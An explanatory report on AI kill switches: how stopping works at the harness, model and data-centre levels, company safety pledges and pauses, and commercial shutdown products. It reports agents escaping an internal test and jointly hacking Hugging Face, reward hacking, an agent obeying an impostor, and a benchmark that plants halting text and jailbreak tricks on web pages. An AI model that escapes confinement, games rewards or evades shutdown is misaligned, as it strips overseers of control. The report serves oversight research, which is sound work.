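# Kill-switch agreements for AI systems: how they would work, why companies resist them, and what could serve as a last resort

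## What an AI kill switch is and what it would act on

An AI kill switch is a means, prepared in advance, of quickly stopping an AI system that begins to do harm. The idea comes from heavy industry. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly defines the AI version as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down whatever it believes is contributing to a harmful event. A kill switch is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed. A kill-switch agreement is a pledge, contract, law or treaty that obliges companies to keep one and specifies when they must use it.

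The harm may be ordinary, such as a program deleting the wrong files. But lawmakers mainly have in mind loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that its developer or operator did not intend and they cannot easily correct it.

The existing ways to stop an AI system only loosely fit the word "switch". In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. For AI, he says, the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agree that there is no single button. Each sent the governor of California proposals on emergency stops in October 2026. According to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных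 ИИ* (2026), OpenAI argued that no universal button exists, and that a stop might mean ending a training run, isolating one system, cutting off its tools or network, or suspending a whole service. Anthropic preferred the term "circuit breaker", for controls that can act on a single customer or an entire model. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it also wants legal duties shared among everyone who controls part of the system, but the technical point holds up when one follows a single request through the system.

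### One request, from the user to the data centre

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant to find the unpaid invoices in her accounts and email a reminder to each late customer. Her request goes first to a program called the harness. The harness gives an AI model memory, tools (here her accounts and her mailbox) and a loop in which it can act, look at the result and act again. A model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task with little supervision is called an agent. The deployer, the company that offers her the assistant, controls the harness. The shop owner also has a little control, because she can revoke the assistant's access to her mailbox.

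The harness passes the request to the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it to produce an answer is called inference. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. A developer that does this can refuse a request, close a customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computers can run a copy of these open-weight models. OpenAI conceded in its letter that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies on other people's machines.

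Inference runs on specialised chips in data centres, which supply power, cooling and a network connection. People who work on AI policy call the chips and data centres together "compute", and developers often rent it. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, published in July 2026 by the English industry association NEPIC, reports that nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres, so the simplest, though crudest, way to stop one is to disconnect its users from the data centre or shut the data centre down. Copies on a local device or a firm's own premises are harder to stop, because the person giving the command needs remote access, which the owner may have disabled.

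The model returns only text requesting an email, and the harness, which holds the mailbox password, sends it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, rightly emphasizes this division. The harness is conventional software, so revoking a password or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

The same division explains why stopping one part may not stop the rest. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the reminders already sent cannot be recalled, and a harness that can call several models may switch to another. The developer, deployer and data-centre operator can each stop part of the activity, but on Perez's analysis none of them can stop all of it. The shop owner, who may be the first to notice that the reminders are going to the wrong people, has the least control. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed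 in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, points out that a customer cannot unplug a system that is no longer on the customer's premises.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an officer of the software vendor ThoughtSpot, describes large firms that run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, where shutting everything down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. This is a good argument against a single master switch but a weaker one against kill switches in general, because most layers offer narrow stops as well as broad ones. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and that data centre staff can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Lawyers and engineers use the term "graduated response" for a plan that moves from slowing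 a system to suspending it and then to full shutdown.

### Halting development and stopping a running system

Journalists use "kill switch" for two different things. In May 2024, after a summit in Seoul, Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, applied the term to a promise by 16 companies about future models. They would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Sloan noted that the promise had no legal force and that nobody had yet defined the thresholds. Two years later, the press report *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, carried on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), used the term for a bill that would let the US government order companies to turn off AI tools that threaten the public.

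A halt to development affects the next model and leaves every model already in service running. The burden falls mainly on the developer. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model had gained unauthorised access to the internet, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that autumn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked that the US government have the power to halt development temporarily, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on 30 November. Turning off a running system, unlike delaying a training run, takes an existing product away from its users, and it may have to happen within minutes.

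Internal testing doesn't fit neatly under either training or release, because a model can run at scale before its developer releases it. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents were undergoing an internal test of their hacking abilities. By Perez's account, they escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Stopping those agents meant stopping a running system that no customer was using. An agreement that covers only released products would miss such a case, and one that covers only future training might miss it too. Anthropic's proposal to California would cover it, because the state's attorney general could ask a court to suspend a dangerous model's deployment, internal use or further development.

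### Pledges, contracts, statutes and treaties

Agreements differ mostly in who can enforce them. Under a voluntary pledge, like the one made in Seoul, enforcement depends on the company's conscience and its concern for its reputation. Leading AI companies signed another such accord with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as consisting largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors.

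Private contracts have attracted less notice. Bhargava says some companies already ask their AI suppliers for terms resembling a kill switch, because they do not want to wait for legislation and know they cannot control the supplier's system themselves. A court can enforce such a term, but only the parties can invoke it, and a customer bargains to protect its own business rather than strangers whom the system might harm.

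A statute can bind companies that would not sign a voluntary agreement. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and a South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services" at the request of a government agency. The nearest equivalent in the United States is a House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

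The case for a treaty is that national law applies only within a country's borders, while copies of a model and the data centres that run it may be in several countries. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but Perez lists it among the instruments that set up no institutional means of carrying out a stop. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, but the pact remains a proposal.

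### The four questions an arrangement must answer

Choosing a form settles who is bound. It does not settle what happens on the day. Perez argues that people go wrong by picturing a device when they should picture an institution, and he sets out four questions that any arrangement for stopping a technology has to answer:

1. What is it technically possible to stop? This includes where in the system, how fast, and with what harm to others.
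2. Who may order a stop, under what conditions, and over whose objections? An instruction from someone with that authority is a shutdown order.
3. What evidence suffices? The event or finding that permits or requires a stop is its trigger.
4. Whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is there: anyone's, or only an expert's?

His everyday example is the red button beside an escalator. On the first question, an escalator does about as well as any machine could. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked button before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died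 ten days later.

Nothing in Perez's account suggests that the button was faulty. In principle the other three questions had easy answers as well, since anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency, the danger was in plain sight, and recognising it took no training. But a button cannot supply those answers. They have to come from rules, signs and habit, and that morning they did not reach the people walking past. (What the riders were thinking, nobody knows.)

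People can also press the button when they should not. An emergency stop is abrupt and can injure riders, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, once avoided publicising its buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, it was stopped within about two minutes. A button was there both times, but people were readier to use it the second time. News of the first death may have contributed as much to this as the campaign, and one incident proves little.

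For AI, the last three questions have no easy answers, even in principle. On authority, no single body, public or private, has the right to stop every part of an AI agent's activity, and an agent may also obey someone who has no right to stop any of it. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

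The company that profits from an AI system usually judges whether the evidence of trouble is serious enough to justify shutting it down, and a capable system may be able to falsify that evidence. The security company CrowdStrike now sells an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates misbehaving agents inside one organisation. But as Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, pointed out in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, having a way to stop an agent doesn't help people decide when to use it.

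The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to know what to shut down. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, nobody had connected the harm Hugging Face knew about to the agents OpenAI knew about. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that anyone issuing a shutdown order work out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. People can answer these questions in time during an emergency only if someone has settled the rules on authority and evidence beforehand.

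Perez may put too much weight on law. He writes that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem, but his own data are mixed. He had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In cases of fraud, deepfakes and the like where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. It is therefore still unclear whether the systems that worry people most can technically be stopped.

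### Where things stand in December 2026

Companies have internal controls that let them shut off their own systems. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in June 2026, after a US export-control order that was not designed as a kill switch. But no dedicated shutdown system spans companies or countries. Perez examined forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven, none of which fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a congressional committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and AP reported on 4 December that Congress had reached no clear consensus on which ideas might become law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*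 (2026) describes an expert panel's recommendation that California officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The legislature has yet to act on it. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill, arguing that blocking access to models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

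## What companies have promised so far

Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems, so the United States relies mostly on companies' promises. The promise best known as a kill-switch agreement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Its 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai. Sloan's headline presented it as protection against "Terminator-style risks", and SecurityWeek wrote that in extreme cases the companies "will have to hit the kill switch".

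The text of the commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not contain the words "switch" or "shutdown". Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". If a model reached a threshold, the company would look for safeguards, and it could continue if it judged that they brought the remaining risk back below the threshold. The promise not to develop or deploy the model applied only if no safeguards could do this. Crossing a threshold therefore would not by itself require a company to stop, although Sloan's summary of the policy suggests that it would.

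The promise clearly covers models that a company has not yet built or released. It is less clear whether a company must also withdraw a model from customers who already have it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, read the promise broadly. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he welcomed a commitment by companies "to halt their models" until they could make them safe. Perez reads it more narrowly, as a promise to delay or withhold models. Perez's reading fits the wording better, because the text includes no steps for taking a released model out of service.

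The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and assess whether a model has crossed one. They attached no penalty for breaking the commitments. They promised to assign responsibility internally and to publish how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would reveal too much commercial information relative to the public benefit. They also promised to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all", and they can change their approach if they give public reasons.

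Such promises were already open to some doubt. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Bengio himself said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the Seoul promise.

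### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The signatories agreed to turn these commitments into published safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anthropic already had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. It specified the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

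Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues more fully in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It reasons that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

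Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors can make such an argument themselves. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards match theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to keep up, but it may not delay anything.

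This leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. The standard for "highly capable" is also demanding. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could stand in for a world-leading weapons biologist would not meet that definition on this ground alone, though Anthropic plans other safeguards for it. The company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which Anthropic (2026) added to the policy in April after readers asked for clarity.

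In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Whether Anthropic "broke" its pledge is open to dispute, since it had always described the policy as a living document and announced the change openly. But the critics' objection applies either way, because other people can't rely much on a pledge that a company can withdraw before keeping it becomes difficult. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which has no exception for what competitors do, except through the clause that lets signatories change their approach.

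### Models already in service

Both the old pledge and the revised one are mainly about whether to build and release the next model. Perez reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running or commits the developer to building models that someone can interrupt.

The July text of Anthropic's policy largely supports his view. The company commits to publishing a report every three to six months on its systems' risks and on how it decided whether to "continue" development and deployment. Those deliberations could lead it to withdraw a model, but the policy has no procedure for making that decision within hours.

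For the other two companies, the finding rests on Perez's reading. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind responds to an unacceptable risk by not deploying the model, which it decides before release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. To guard against a model that pursues its own aims, OpenAI relies on containment, restricting the permissions and connections through which the model could do damage. Perez's survey leaves out Meta and xAI, both of which signed in Seoul, so its findings can't be generalized to every frontier developer.

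Two other documents come closer. Microsoft's 2022 general standard for its AI products requires developers to make sure that the people overseeing a system understand when and how to interrupt it, and to describe how long it would take to switch off a feature at every endpoint. As Perez points out, this assumes that someone has built a way to interrupt the system. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on withdrawal. Companies that sign it agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable, though each company decides for itself whether they are.

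The companies can stop their models, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it withdrew two of its own under a government order. But the frameworks contain no public commitment to do this on their own initiative, so outsiders have no standard by which to judge a company that refuses.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as their models grow more capable. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator proposal.

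Embedded evaluators would judge the evidence about a company's model alongside the company itself. The need for them may be growing. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". But an evaluator who sees something alarming still needs someone with the authority to act on it. Perez observes that the September proposals concern the pace of development and do not set terms for stopping a system in operation. He would also make access to the evidence enforceable, so that a company could not withdraw it at will.

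The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in Seoul, are not among the signatories that Perez lists. Officially titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord recommends that each company set up four layers of oversight:

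- internal controls
- an internal team
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board

The accord is voluntary. Trump said, "I think it's morally binding", and the signatories added only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Perez found nothing in the accord about stopping an AI system, and he leaves its row blank in his table of forty instruments. An auditor or a board committee might recommend a shutdown, but the company would be free to ignore the advice.

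### Five pauses in 2026

Companies have nevertheless stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic did so at least five times between them in 2026. That count excludes Anthropic's June withdrawal and a delay to GPT-5.6 that OpenAI accepted under protest at the government's request.

Three of the cases involve Anthropic. In February it rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In April it froze its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn by trial and error. In the autumn it delayed its next training run.

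OpenAI's first pause, in August, concerned Astra, a model then in development. In September, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Evaluating a model means running it, so the second pause halted running systems, though only inside the company.

The Astra case is the most instructive because OpenAI linked it to a threshold in its own framework. The company reported that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. It then paused internal activities that did not meet strengthened security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access. Perez notes that development continued. OpenAI was cautious in acting before it had confirmed the result, but a stricter rule would count "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold and require the full halt. OpenAI alone chose between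 these two approaches.

These episodes suggest that companies can stop voluntarily despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company would shut down a product when it mattered, since none of the five took a released model away from paying customers. Each company also decided when to pause, what to pause and for how long. Anthropic did not disclose the February and April episodes until 31 August, so for months outsiders could not ask whether it had stopped enough or resumed too soon. In the same disclosure, it called for a lawful, verifiable mechanism for developers to slow down together.

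### What the promises lack

Such a mechanism would need a defined trigger, which the companies have found hard to write. Anthropic admits it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It has reworded its threshold for automated research twice since February, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty looks genuine, given how fast the models and the tests for them change, but it means nobody can say beforehand what finding would oblige the company to stop.

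Outside verification is mostly an intention so far. Anthropic's own policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has cut significant information from the public version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers have 30 days to publish comments but cannot block anything, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision. A yearly third-party check covers procedure but not results. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

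None of these promises sets a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company must tell its board of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to tell the public. The Seoul signatories and the companies in the White House accord risk only their reputations.

The companies have set few rules for restarting. Under Anthropic's policy, a delay can end if the company has made a strong case that the risk is contained, or if a competitor has caught up, which would not make the model safer. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On the wording that Perez reports, OpenAI would not need to have built them. The three developers' frameworks include no test for when a model withdrawn from service may return.

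## Stopping a model or agent through the companies that run it

A company can keep a promise to stop an AI system only if it controls a part the system needs. Feldgoise and colleagues sort these parts into "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings up to the software and network connections through which a model acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies who have technical control of the switch and would carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the company that developed the model.

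The choice of action depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to a malicious user of a commercial model by filtering the user's network address, restricting access to the model, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped confinement without its operator's knowledge may require several broad switches, whose owners would have to coordinate.

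Six of the available controls work through software. The table runs from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Control | Who holds it | What it stops | What keeps running | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The user or the deployer | One conversation or task | Other sessions, and instructions already sent | One unfinished task |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The deployer's administrator, or whoever issued them | Access to every system that checks those credentials | The agent's own program, and any access it has by another route | All of that agent's work |
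| Suspend an account | The company that supplies the model | All use of the model through that account | The customer's harness, and its accounts with other suppliers | The customer's well-behaved agents too |
| Disable a capability | The deployer for one tool, the developer for a whole type of request | One kind of action | Everything else | People with a legitimate need for that action |
| Cut access to a model | The developer, and any cloud company that also offers the model | All use of the model through them | Other models, and copies held elsewhere | Every customer who relies on the model |
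| Stop all inference | The developer, or the operator of the servers | Every model on those servers | Harnesses, competitors' models and copies held elsewhere | The whole service |

### How the six controls work

Ending a session is the mildest measure. TechTarget describes a version called session quarantine, which suspends one thread of work without crashing the agent. Staff can then fix the fault and resume the work, or restore altered files to an earlier state.

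Some products lack even a documented way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had none, although they run without supervision. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. The index is based on public documents, not product tests, so some of these agents may have an undocumented stop button, though a customer who needed it quickly might not find it.

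Ending a session also does not recall what the agent has already sent. If the agent sent a payment instruction, as in an example from Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

Revoking an agent's credentials goes further. An agent gets into other systems by presenting a password, a key or a token (a temporary digital pass). Perez counts removing an agent's identity and authorisations as a hard stop, and removing some of its permissions or tools as a soft one. Even a hard stop may take time. According to the June 2026 instructions from Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, an administrator must disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already holds remain valid until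 they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. An agent with a one-hour token could therefore keep working for most of an hour after being disabled.

Short-lived credentials reduce this problem, because an agent stops by default when nobody renews them. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, along with a separate identity for each agent. If an agent uses its owner's login, an administrator can't lock out one without the other.

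Suspending an account is simpler, because the supplier can do it without the customer's help. But the supplier may know little about what the customer's agents are doing, and the suspension stops all of them. Disabling a capability removes one ability and leaves the rest. Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch*, a manual for a product that controls agents' access to tools, shows how to stop an agent from deleting calendar events while still letting it read and create them.

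A developer can restrict a capability for all users at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, and they sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Cybersecurity defenders also need to ask about hacking, so Anthropic gave a small group of them a version with some safeguards lifted, as Perez recounts. This kind of control depends on the classifier's accuracy, and users look for ways around it.

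The last two controls are the least selective. A developer can withdraw a model without knowing which customer is causing the trouble, but every customer then loses the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that this could disrupt customers' work overnight. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping all inference in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power or the internet connection. This would also stop everything else running there.

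### Kill switches on the market

Several companies now sell the narrower controls as products. MuleSoft, owned by the business software company Salesforce, calls its product Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. MuleSoft claims "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it".

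The company's manual, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes something more limited. An agent's requests to a model pass through a checkpoint called a model proxy, and each request carries a signed token that identifies the agent. Monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, and a person reviews the flag and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If they do, the proxy refuses requests from that identity until someone restores its access, which takes seconds. But administrators must install the switch on each proxy separately, and the company promises a block only at proxies that have it. The switch would not block an agent that reached a model by another route, such as a key to an employee's private account.

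Other products differ mainly in what they disconnect. JetStream's switch revokes one agent's access rights and leaves other agents running, according to the company's announcement in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). The switch also records who stopped the agent and when. Notion's *Update agent status* explains that an administrator of the workplace application can disable an agent so that events no longer trigger it. TechTarget describes circuit breakers that halt an agent without human action when it exceeds a limit on spending or request rate.

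These are the sellers' own accounts, and a buyer would want to test them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. It recommends drilling agents in teams, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together even though their operators meant to keep them apart.

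All these products also depend on an organisation wanting to stop its own agents, and they give it no power over anyone else's. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

### Why stopping the model may not stop the agent

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the harness is like the stage and script. If the actor drops out, an understudy can take over. Nguyen said that if he lost access to OpenAI's model, he could switch to Anthropic's, and then to one from Amazon, Google, xAI or a Chinese company.

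Some products already make such a change easy. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of their 30 agents let users choose among models from different companies. These agents don't necessarily switch automatically when one model fails, but a programmer can add that without much trouble. The same index also gives some reason to think model-level stops could work. Almost all of the 30 agents relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most of today's commercial agents would have no model to run on if all three companies cut them off together, but one company acting alone could not achieve this.

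Nguyen concludes that someone has to shut down the harness. He thinks this is difficult because a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. In his view, the only guaranteed kill switch would be to shut down the whole internet.

That is true only if a guarantee has to cover every possible copy. Thirty lines of code can't do much without a model to call, a computer to run on and credentials for the systems they act on, and each of these has an owner who can withdraw it. In most incidents, people would only need to find the copies that are running and cut enough of these connections.

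Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes this approach in guidance published in August 2026. The agency warns that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure running its model, Gulf News reports. The NCSC also advises organisations to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separate where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This separation helps staff cut one part off from the others.

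### One agent, two models and a rented server

Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to rebook customers after an airline cancels their flights. The agency runs the harness on a server rented from a hosting company. The harness sends requests to developer A's model and, if that model does not respond, to developer B's. It holds credentials for the agency's mailbox, its payment account and an airline's booking system. One night, a fault makes the agent rebook people whose flights are running normally and charge them for the change.

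If someone at the agency is awake, they can stop the harness, and only the cleanup remains. If nobody answers the phone, developer A can suspend the agency's account, but the harness then switches to developer B's model. B can also suspend the agency's account, but someone has to warn B first, because it has seen only ordinary-looking requests about flights. Once the agency has lost access to both models, the agent can't make new decisions, although the harness may still send queued bookings. The hosting company could stop those by shutting down the server, unless another copy of the harness is running elsewhere.

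To be confident of a complete stop, all of these parties would have to act:

1. The travel agency stops the harness and looks for other copies and automatic restarts.
2. Developer A suspends the agency's account.
3. Developer B does the same.
4. The hosting company isolates or shuts down the server, and preserves its contents so that investigators can find the fault.
5. The mail provider, the payment company and the airline revoke the agent's credentials, including tokens that have not yet expired.
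6. The payment company and the airline trace the instructions they have already received and cancel those they can.

A shorter list of companies to contact might be enough. The hosting company could end the episode by itself if there is only one copy and nothing is pending, but it can't know whether that is the case. Only the agency knows who all the parties are. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT staff to take an inventory of their agents. It would help if the inventory also listed each agent's suppliers and their emergency contacts.

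### Copies outside the developer's reach

When a developer suspends an account or withdraws a model, its servers start refusing requests. This can't stop an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, because requests to that model don't go through the developer's servers. The same applies to stolen weights, which a thief could keep running after the developer had shut down its own service.

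A developer might build a remote shutdown command into the software it distributes with a model, but users can disable such a command on their own machines. People who have a model's weights can also alter the model itself. For example, Hugging Face hosts "uncensored" versions of the open-weight model Qwen, from which users have removed the safety training.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is a strong objection to any plan to switch off AI in general, but it matters less when one identifiable system is doing harm, because companies other than the developer can still act against it.

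A hosting company can shut down a server no matter who made the model on it, although it may not know what its customers are running. A platform that distributes weights can take down the file, which prevents new downloads from that platform but doesn't affect copies people already have.

The websites and services an agent uses can also block it if they can recognise it, but many agents are hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied published both a stable name and the network addresses they used, so that a website could verify them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. These agents are commercial products whose makers have reputations to protect. Someone using a stolen model to commit fraud would have a strong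 reason to disguise it, and a website would have to detect it by its behaviour, as it does with any other attacker.

### Using text to make an agent halt

A website can show text to an agent even if it cannot recognise the agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), a paper from the South Korean university POSTECH, tests whether such text can make a misbehaving agent halt, using a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The method needs no access to the model or its harness, so in principle it could also work on open-weight and stolen models.

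They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, among them collecting personal data, harassing people and scanning sites for security holes. Each request used one of ten known tricks for getting a model to comply. The researchers placed a halting text on the second page that the agent visited. They tried four kinds:

- a command dressed up as a message from the agent's own platform
- a legal notice forbidding automated access and citing real statutes
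- a string of near-gibberish, which an algorithm had tuned to make a model refuse
- a text called AutoGuard, which other models had written and improved by trial and error, and which tries to convince the agent that it has no authorisation for its task

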